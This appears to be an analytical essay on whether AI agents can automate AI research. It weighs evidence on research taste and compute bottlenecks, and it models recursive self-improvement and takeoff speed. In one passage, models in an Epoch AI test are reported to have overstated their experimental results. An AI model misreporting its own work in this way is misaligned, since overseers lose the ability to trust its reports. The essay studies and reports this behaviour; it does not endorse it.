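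When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of research taste they did not test, such as picking problems worth solving, improve as fast as the parts they tested.

### Interpreting the result

Jaffe and Sherburn found that, in the transcripts they reviewed, the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

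Such mistakes do less harm in TasteVal, because the next score often exposes them, but a research paper has no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects and asked the projects' authors to review the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both results. A repeat with a different model and different agent software had the same problems. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the work comes from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, whose researchers recorded their predictions before the runs.

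Two projects are a tiny sample, and authors who already have an answer may judge a different one too harshly. But they also know the difficult parts of the question better than any other reviewer. The rejections are fairly good evidence that in mid-2026 an agent could not yet take a research question from start to finish without a person checking the conclusions.

### Finding a new idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results, which is a problem for a lab that wants to stop reviewing its agents' work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but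 they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

The human baseline in this test is very high because Epoch AI picked a method that had already succeeded, and many researchers must have tried other ideas that failed. The test doesn't show how an ordinary researcher would have done with the same budget.

For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the tested models' final submissions by novelty. The submissions tuned a known recipe, combined published methods or modified one. None contained a truly new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuning, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent were modifications. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention,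 or the problems may not need it.

The AI company Prime Intellect found much the same in its own tests of AI research. Its agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they relied on other people's proposals, so the company cut off their internet access. Even then, the winning ingredients all resembled methods in the literature. The company also found that models differed widely in how well they chose and ran experiments and interpreted noisy results.

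AI agents can still make substantial progress with known methods, however. At Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That is a stronger human comparison than most tests have, but people had already made the hardest judgment when they decided that these ten failures mattered and worked out how to measure them. The results also don't show that the same methods would work on a frontier model. Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a researcher gave a team of agents a direction. The agents beat the company's baseline on a problem about supervising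 AI, but according to Clark, the gains had not carried over to a production model.

### Deciding what is worth doing

Strategic taste is hard to test because it can take months or years to find out whether a research direction was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, experienced researchers rated them, and the team kept 92 pairs for which people tended to agree on the better proposal. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

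Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the exact order of the models means little. Still, if this kind of judgment were improving as fast as efficiency on TasteVal, the newer models should have done clearly better than the older ones.

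The comparison with people is not quite fair. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers discussed and adjusted their ratings, which the models could not do, and that the researchers agreed more than chance would predict only after this discussion. The team conceded both points but preferred to vary how long each model thinks. A deeper problem is that nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so a model that disagrees with the experts could be right.

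*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's existing tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge the models' designs, but their standards may be high. The result would be more informative if we also knew what share of human proposals they find useful.

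Other evidence from Anthropic is more favorable to AI. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test in which the company compared researchers' next steps in real research sessions with steps proposed by AI. The AI's step was judged better in 50 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60 percent with Claude Mythos. The test mostly covers tactical taste, because the researcher had already chosen the project. A step that looks better also may not lead to a better result.

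According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic made the bolder claim in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index, which showed Claude leading only 26 percent of research and development work two months later. Counting decisions is also misleading, because a few of them determine which hundreds of others come up. If people make 5 percent of the decisions and those settle what the lab works on, all the other work can still have to wait for people.

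### Does AI succeed only where results are easy to score?

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains the pattern well (SWE stands for software engineering). When a result is easy to check, an agent can write tests, try something, see what failed and try again, so a poor decision rarely ruins the project. AI companies can also train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. Redwood Research therefore expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work.

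The author's own trials in early 2026 fit this. On two large software projects, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem that was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It got no further because it struggled to find good ideas, decide which to pursue and divide its effort among them, and it spent most of its time on small tweaks.

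METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar gap. When progress was easy to verify, agents at AI companies could finish projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when they needed strategic judgment. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that performance drops substantially when work is scored holistically instead of automatically; an automatic test may pass code that a person would reject.

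Tasks that are hard to score also tend to be longer and vaguer, so comparisons like these don't isolate the effect of scoring. In a cleaner test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores for four TasteVal problems but kept everything else the same. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, these drops of about half could be due to chance. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

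If the effect is real, it is smaller than it sounds, because at one doubling every three months, losing half sets a model back three months. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden. But each problem still had a right answer that a model could try to guess, and Opus 5.0 often used public data to build its own test that resembled the hidden one. By contrast, a scientist choosing a research program may not know what to measure.

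The models did badly on Epoch AI's test even though it also produced a numerical score, so easy scoring can't fully explain the results. The results make more sense if performance also depends on whether a task requires new ideas or strategic choices.

| | Adapting known methods is enough | New ideas or strategic choices matter |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to score | AI beats experts on TasteVal and on Anthropic's ten alignment failures | AI gets 15 percent or less of the human gain in Epoch AI's test |
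| Hard to score | AI roughly matches researchers at proposing the next step | AI falls short in TASTE, in METR's evaluation design and with the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study |

Each cell rests on only one to three studies, with different models and human baselines, so the boundaries could easily move. Most benchmarks also fall in the top row. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that evaluators need tasks a machine can mark, so they choose work that is more clear-cut than real jobs. He calculates that benchmark trends overstate the length of tasks AI can do reliably inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 30.

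Redwood Research also wrote that AI seemed at least several years from matching top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments. Opus 5.5 beat experts at using chip time before the end of that year, though only on cheap experiments. This result is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will take many years to develop strategic taste, though the evidence that AI has it is still weak.

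### Is self-improvement "lossy"?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects judgment to keep slowing the loop even as AI does more of the work. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He argues that a runaway loop requires models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that get bigger each time, and no new friction. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

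Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't reliably make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, and balancing many measures is a different skill from improving one. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, Lambert says over 90 percent of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

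He also expects more loss and repetition as a lab adds agents and computing power, and he cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

The obvious reply is that AI can learn to handle these frictions too. Balancing several measures is a skill, and so is coordinating agents so that they don't repeat each other's work. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues more generally that AI mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, which takes a lot of engineering and few radical insights. He notes that AI systems already manage other AI systems. He thinks there is a more than 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. But he grants that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, and that without them it would improve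 itself more slowly.

Early 2026 results on PostTrainBench, a benchmark that both of them discuss, supported Lambert. Agents had to post-train small open models, and the best scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions that the models' developers had released. The agents had the easier job, because each had to improve only one ability at a time, whereas the developers had to make a model that was good at many things.

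Since then OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train a smaller model called Luna, from a prompt that The Decoder describes as fairly underspecified. Lambert thought this kind of work would resist automation, so the example weakens his claim about narrowness. But it is only one case, and a smaller model is easier to post-train than a lab's next flagship.

The reply is less convincing against the complexity brake. If good ideas are getting harder to find, they get harder for automated researchers to find too, so AI would have to improve at research faster than research gets harder.

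Training AI to have better judgment also takes feedback, which is expensive for the decisions that matter most. A lab can let a model practice on thousands of small experiments, but it can't run thousands of flagship training runs to teach the model which ones were worth doing. Redwood Research makes a similar point but thinks skill learned on cheap experiments might carry over to expensive ones without much trouble. TasteVal can't show whether it does, because each of its runs uses only one chip.

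## Does AI research run out of computing power for experiments?

Even an AI with excellent judgment would have to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new training method will help, so they try it, and every trial uses chips. In the 20-day research cycle, the wait for experiments limits the speed-up to 3.3 times, even if everything else takes no time. If the lab chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as people do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the limit would rise to about 7.7 times.

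AI systems that do research also use chips that could run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, and if it started well below that, the agents may still leave most of the chips free for experiments.

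How much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute. If σ is below 1, even unlimited research labor can speed up research only by a limited amount without more compute. Some takeoff models omit this constraint. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only how AI labor replaces human labor, and acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could prevent a takeoff that is possible in its model.

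### What AI labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate this σ from AI labs, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at what labs bought as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab should buy far more compute per employee if the two inputs replace each other easily, but the ratio should hardly change if they are strong complements.

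Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of four labs: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They took the price of compute to be the cost of renting the chips each lab was probably using.

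They had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of estimated training compute for every lab and year. They took this ratio from the news outlet The Information, which had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024.

They then estimated σ in two ways. The first uses the raw amount of research compute, so a given amount counts the same in 2014 and 2024. The second divides research compute by the lab's training compute for that year, which gives the number of experiments the lab could run at the scale of its leading models.

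| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers produces no extra progress without more experiments.

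A made-up example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2, because the lab has shifted its spending heavily toward the cheaper input. But suppose its leading models also take 1,000 times as much compute to train as before. An experiment at that scale has become 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the lab can run only a tenth as many per employee. This implies a σ of 0.5. The lab has cut back on experiments by much less than their price rose, which suggests that it can't easily replace them with labor.

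The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that the raw-compute version uses better data. But they also note that if that version were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. In these data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, even though the second version is supposed to measure how well that number and the other input substitute for each other. The ratio may well be wrong, since Denain and Wu later found that final training runs account for only a minority of R&D compute spending, whereas a ratio of one to three makes training the larger part. Even a large error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but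 if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be off.

The finding of easy substitution also disappears in the table's last row, where σ falls just below 1. Once Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the frontier-scale estimate is compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7, which would imply a much milder bottleneck than a σ of zero.

Whitfill and Wu model a takeoff in which AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, whether a takeoff happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off no matter how many AI researchers the lab runs. A takeoff would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

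Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute teams get, then measure how much progress each team makes. Labs could make this cheaper by using AI agents in place of the extra researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Any of these would be better evidence than ten years of guessed budgets, though we could infer little from a doubling about the effect of a million additional AI researchers.

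### Can better research make do with fewer chips?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software-only takeoff, but argues that it probably wouldn't stop one early on. He responds to a calculation by Epoch AI that uses an estimate from American manufacturing of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital, 0.7. If σ is the same for labor and compute in AI research, and the two start out equally important, unlimited AI labor could make software progress only about six times as fast. Other estimates of σ from the wider economy would limit the speedup to between about 2 and 100 times.

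Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what a lab could do with abundant labor, such as improving every part of its software or stopping hopeless experiments early. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options. His estimate is an informed judgment, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

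He says the exact value within his range matters little at first, but the results diverge fairly early. By the same formula, with 1,000 times as much research labor, progress is about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much labor, progress is 20 times as fast at the lower value and 316 times as fast at the higher one.

Several of his arguments concern the economic estimates of σ. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because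 firms need time to reorganize around a plentiful input, and fast AI workers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust using a σ from manufacturing for AI research, but most of them don't show that the true value is higher.

Davidson's other arguments are about how a lab could get more out of its chips. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Efficiency has certainly improved a lot in the past, which supports this argument. But if the lab also uses the better software to build a more capable leading model, it can't run any more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so frontier-scale experiments have become scarcer, yet software progress hasn't slowed. That is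 a strong argument against a σ near zero, if software progress has been measured correctly.

A lab might also learn from experiments far below frontier scale. The best evidence for this is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. All of them were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips.

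The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which a single H100 chip running at full speed could do in about 11 hours. A TasteVal run gets 40 hours on the same chip.

These figures leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and unpublished discoveries at closed labs. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical such innovation will take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, about 25,000 times as many as the transformer took. Some of that growth may have occurred only because researchers had more chips to use.

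A quarter of Barnett's innovations needed almost no computation to test, which supports Davidson's claim that some progress doesn't depend on large experiments. However, many of these innovations are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers don't need to train a model to check whether they make it worse. Such speedups can still take a lot of hardware to test, and the gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already using half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

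Davidson also mentions better tools around existing models and a cycle in which AI generates its own training data. He argues that a lab needs only one route that works. The evidence for AI-generated training data is mostly that labs already use it, which doesn't show how far it could go without more chips.

Choosing experiments better has the most direct support, from TasteVal, but only for experiments on one chip. Spending patterns, however, suggest that experiments are hard to avoid. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they have relatively few chips and can learn from what richer labs release. If they could easily use a good idea without testing it again, they should be able to skip more of those experiments.

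Despite these bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Effective training compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the software's efficiency.

### How much past progress came from more chips?

The transformer took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit came later, in models far larger than those in the original paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with small models of an older design, the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

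The gap keeps widening when they extend the two curves to larger models. At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they could account for contributed another factor of 2.6. In very small models, all the known improvements together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100.

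*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the usual estimate that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but it warns that its extrapolation ignores how gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a factor of about 3,360. Almost 90 percent of that factor, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the two changes whose benefits increase with compute.

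Suppose a lab adopted the transformer in 2017, added one standard improvement, and then made no further discoveries but bought more chips every year. Its software would seem to get about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like steady software progress may therefore come from old ideas that help more as labs use more chips.

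This matters for a software-only takeoff because that benefit stops growing when the stock of chips does. A leading lab would still be training very large models, so it would keep the gains it already had, and the factor of less than 100 isn't a forecast for it. But past rates of software progress would overstate how quickly new ideas arrive. Davidson's argument that progress continued while frontier-scale experiments became scarcer would also be weaker, because growth in training compute could have hidden a slowdown.

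An improvement that helps mainly at large scale is also harder to find with experiments that use little compute. It may look minor in a small model, or even make the model worse, so a lab that tested only small models would discard it. Barnett's catalog counts the transformer as a discovery that took little compute, but its full value became clear only in much larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so their results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Better tuning might also have made large LSTMs more competitive. However, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the explained progress if the difference between the curves is a quarter larger or smaller. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length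 before answering. It provides convincing evidence that gains can depend heavily on scale, but much weaker evidence of how much recent gains do.

Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because labs kept buying chips and had little reason to look for anything else. If the number of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It is plausible, but academics with small budgets have been looking for years. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years means that efficiency in small models improved by about 50 percent a year at most, and AI researchers would have to improve it much faster.

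### Waiting for the next model to train

Even with plenty of chips and good ideas, a lab could still have to wait for its next model. A leading training run takes about three months, and better software can't make models smarter until someone trains one with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this would delay a takeoff but not prevent it.

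Retraining need not slow acceleration much, mainly because a lab can use more efficient software to finish training sooner instead of making a smarter model. Forethought roughly estimates that, in a fully automated lab, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the time between models, the lab must also halve its training time, which requires one extra doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, which makes acceleration only about 20 percent slower. In a much faster scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, the lab needs two, so retraining slows the most extreme takeoffs the most.

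That calculation assumes that labs shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also modeled a lab that automates its research suddenly, when its training runs still take 100 or 30 days. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, though real progress would reach some other limit first.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 100 days | Months if the first run takes 30 days |
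|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Starting with 100-day training runs makes the takeoff about three times as long, and starting with 30-day runs makes it about twice as long. A lab could avoid some of this delay by improving its current model without retraining it, through fine-tuning (a short round of extra training), better tools or more efficient ways of running it. These gains can come almost immediately, but the takeoff model leaves them out, and it is unclear how much a lab could achieve before it needed a new AI model.

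Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so labs have not been shortening their runs in anticipation of faster progress. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, which labs would reach in about 2027, because longer runs make little economic sense. Faster software progress could lead labs to shorten their runs, since a lab that commits its chips to a nine-month run can't redesign the model to use anything it discovers after the first few weeks. But if AI took over research suddenly, a lab might already be partway through a long run.

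All these delays apply to a takeoff that would otherwise accelerate. In its model, Forethought assumes that more efficient software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

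## If AI did all the research, would progress keep accelerating?

The case most favorable to a takeoff is one in which AI can do every research task and no stage waits for a person. The main dispute in that case is whether progress would keep accelerating. Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but earlier researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Progress keeps accelerating only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

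Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary lab that measures progress in papers. Its one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If each further doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need 3 months to write the next six papers, four researchers need 4.5 months to write the eighteen after that, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the time per doubling falls from 2 months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. If each takes exactly twice as many, every doubling takes 2 months, so progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

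### The growth law

The mathematical version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology (the efficiency of AI software), I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress changes when more people work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, while below 1 some of the extra effort duplicates other work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as A rises.

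If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for I gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. This condition changes if people still do some of the tasks. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

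The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if no effort is duplicated (λ = 1) and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 57 |
| Total for the first ten | 40 | 120 | 295 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. Progress slows but never stops, and a thousandfold gain takes almost 25 years, compared with a little over three years at r = 2.

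Duplicated effort slows the acceleration. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the doubling times add up to 75 months.

Progress could be fast even with an r below 1. Forethought calculates that if full automation began with software efficiency doubling in a month, efficiency could still grow about 30-fold in the first year with an r of 0.7.

### How short can a round of improvement get?

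At r = 2, the eighteenth doubling takes about a day, and efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, nobody working on these models seems to expect that, usually because software must eventually reach some limit. Ord adds a reason that could apply sooner, which is that an AI system has to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. The growth law leaves out this minimum because it treats progress as continuous.

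Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while rounds were getting shorter, then settle at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off. If so, we can infer from r > 1 that progress will accelerate for a time, but not how far.

Ord also points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency or in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence. They account for how many researchers a lab can run, but not for whether a smarter researcher could do something a million ordinary ones could not. He treats the results as something of a lower bound because a lab could also work on making its AI smarter.

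### What the estimates of r say

Economists can estimate r while people still do the research, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is roughly 1.5.

Erdil and colleagues did this for several kinds of software. Ho and Whitfill later repeated the exercise for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and added language models. Forethought has published two broader estimates, which rely partly on judgment. The later one is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

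| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
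| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips | |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software with fixed chips | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (full range) |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The best data are for chess, the only AI field in the table with a central estimate below 1. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests its developers ran each day. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the growth law to the full record gives 0.83. Tests also use computing power, so this estimate may reflect the effect of experiments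 as much as that of researchers.

For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their statistical method gives results fairly close to simple division, but with so little data it could hardly correct an error like the one in chess.

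The evidence for the growth law is weaker than its wide use suggests. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 years of data give about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data can't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. The chess data give weak evidence of an effect.

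### Does r stay above 1 when the chips are fixed?

The estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from growing experiment compute, which would stop growing in a software-only takeoff.

Forethought's August estimate tries to correct for this and several other problems, one step at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
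| Count the fact that more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add fine-tuning, prompting and better tools | 4 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 |
| Remove easy discoveries that only larger hardware made possible | 1.7 |
| Allow for improvements becoming harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Few of these steps are based on direct measurements. The doubling at the first adjustment, for example, is a compromise between an estimated factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and one of 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

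The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small. Elsewhere in the same model, Forethought assumes that labor and experiment compute contribute equally to research. If both had been growing at the same rate, stopping the growth of one would halve r, to 2. The remaining steps, applied in the same proportions, would then lower r to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

Forethought makes a smaller cut partly because the most important experiments may be those at the scale of the leading models, and labs haven't been able to run more of those over time. But if those experiments are what matter, Whitfill and Wu's estimate suggests, based on weak data, that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of them.

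Ho and Whitfill cut the estimated returns by much more. They infer from AI companies' spending that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input. If labor and compute combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, holding compute fixed leaves a third of the returns. Their estimate then falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, and to 0.42 for vision. If labor and compute are stronger complements than this function assumes, the returns would be even lower.

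They also tried replacing the count of papers with OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. This gives an r of just under 1 even before the cut, and about 0.3 after it.

These results are less decisive than they look, because Ho and Whitfill don't include Forethought's upward adjustments for more capable models and for improvements after training. Together, these adjustments multiply r by 2.9, which almost exactly cancels a cut to one third. So the answer depends on how much software progress speeds up research by making AI researchers better, not just more numerous, and nobody has measured this well.

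### What the estimates leave out

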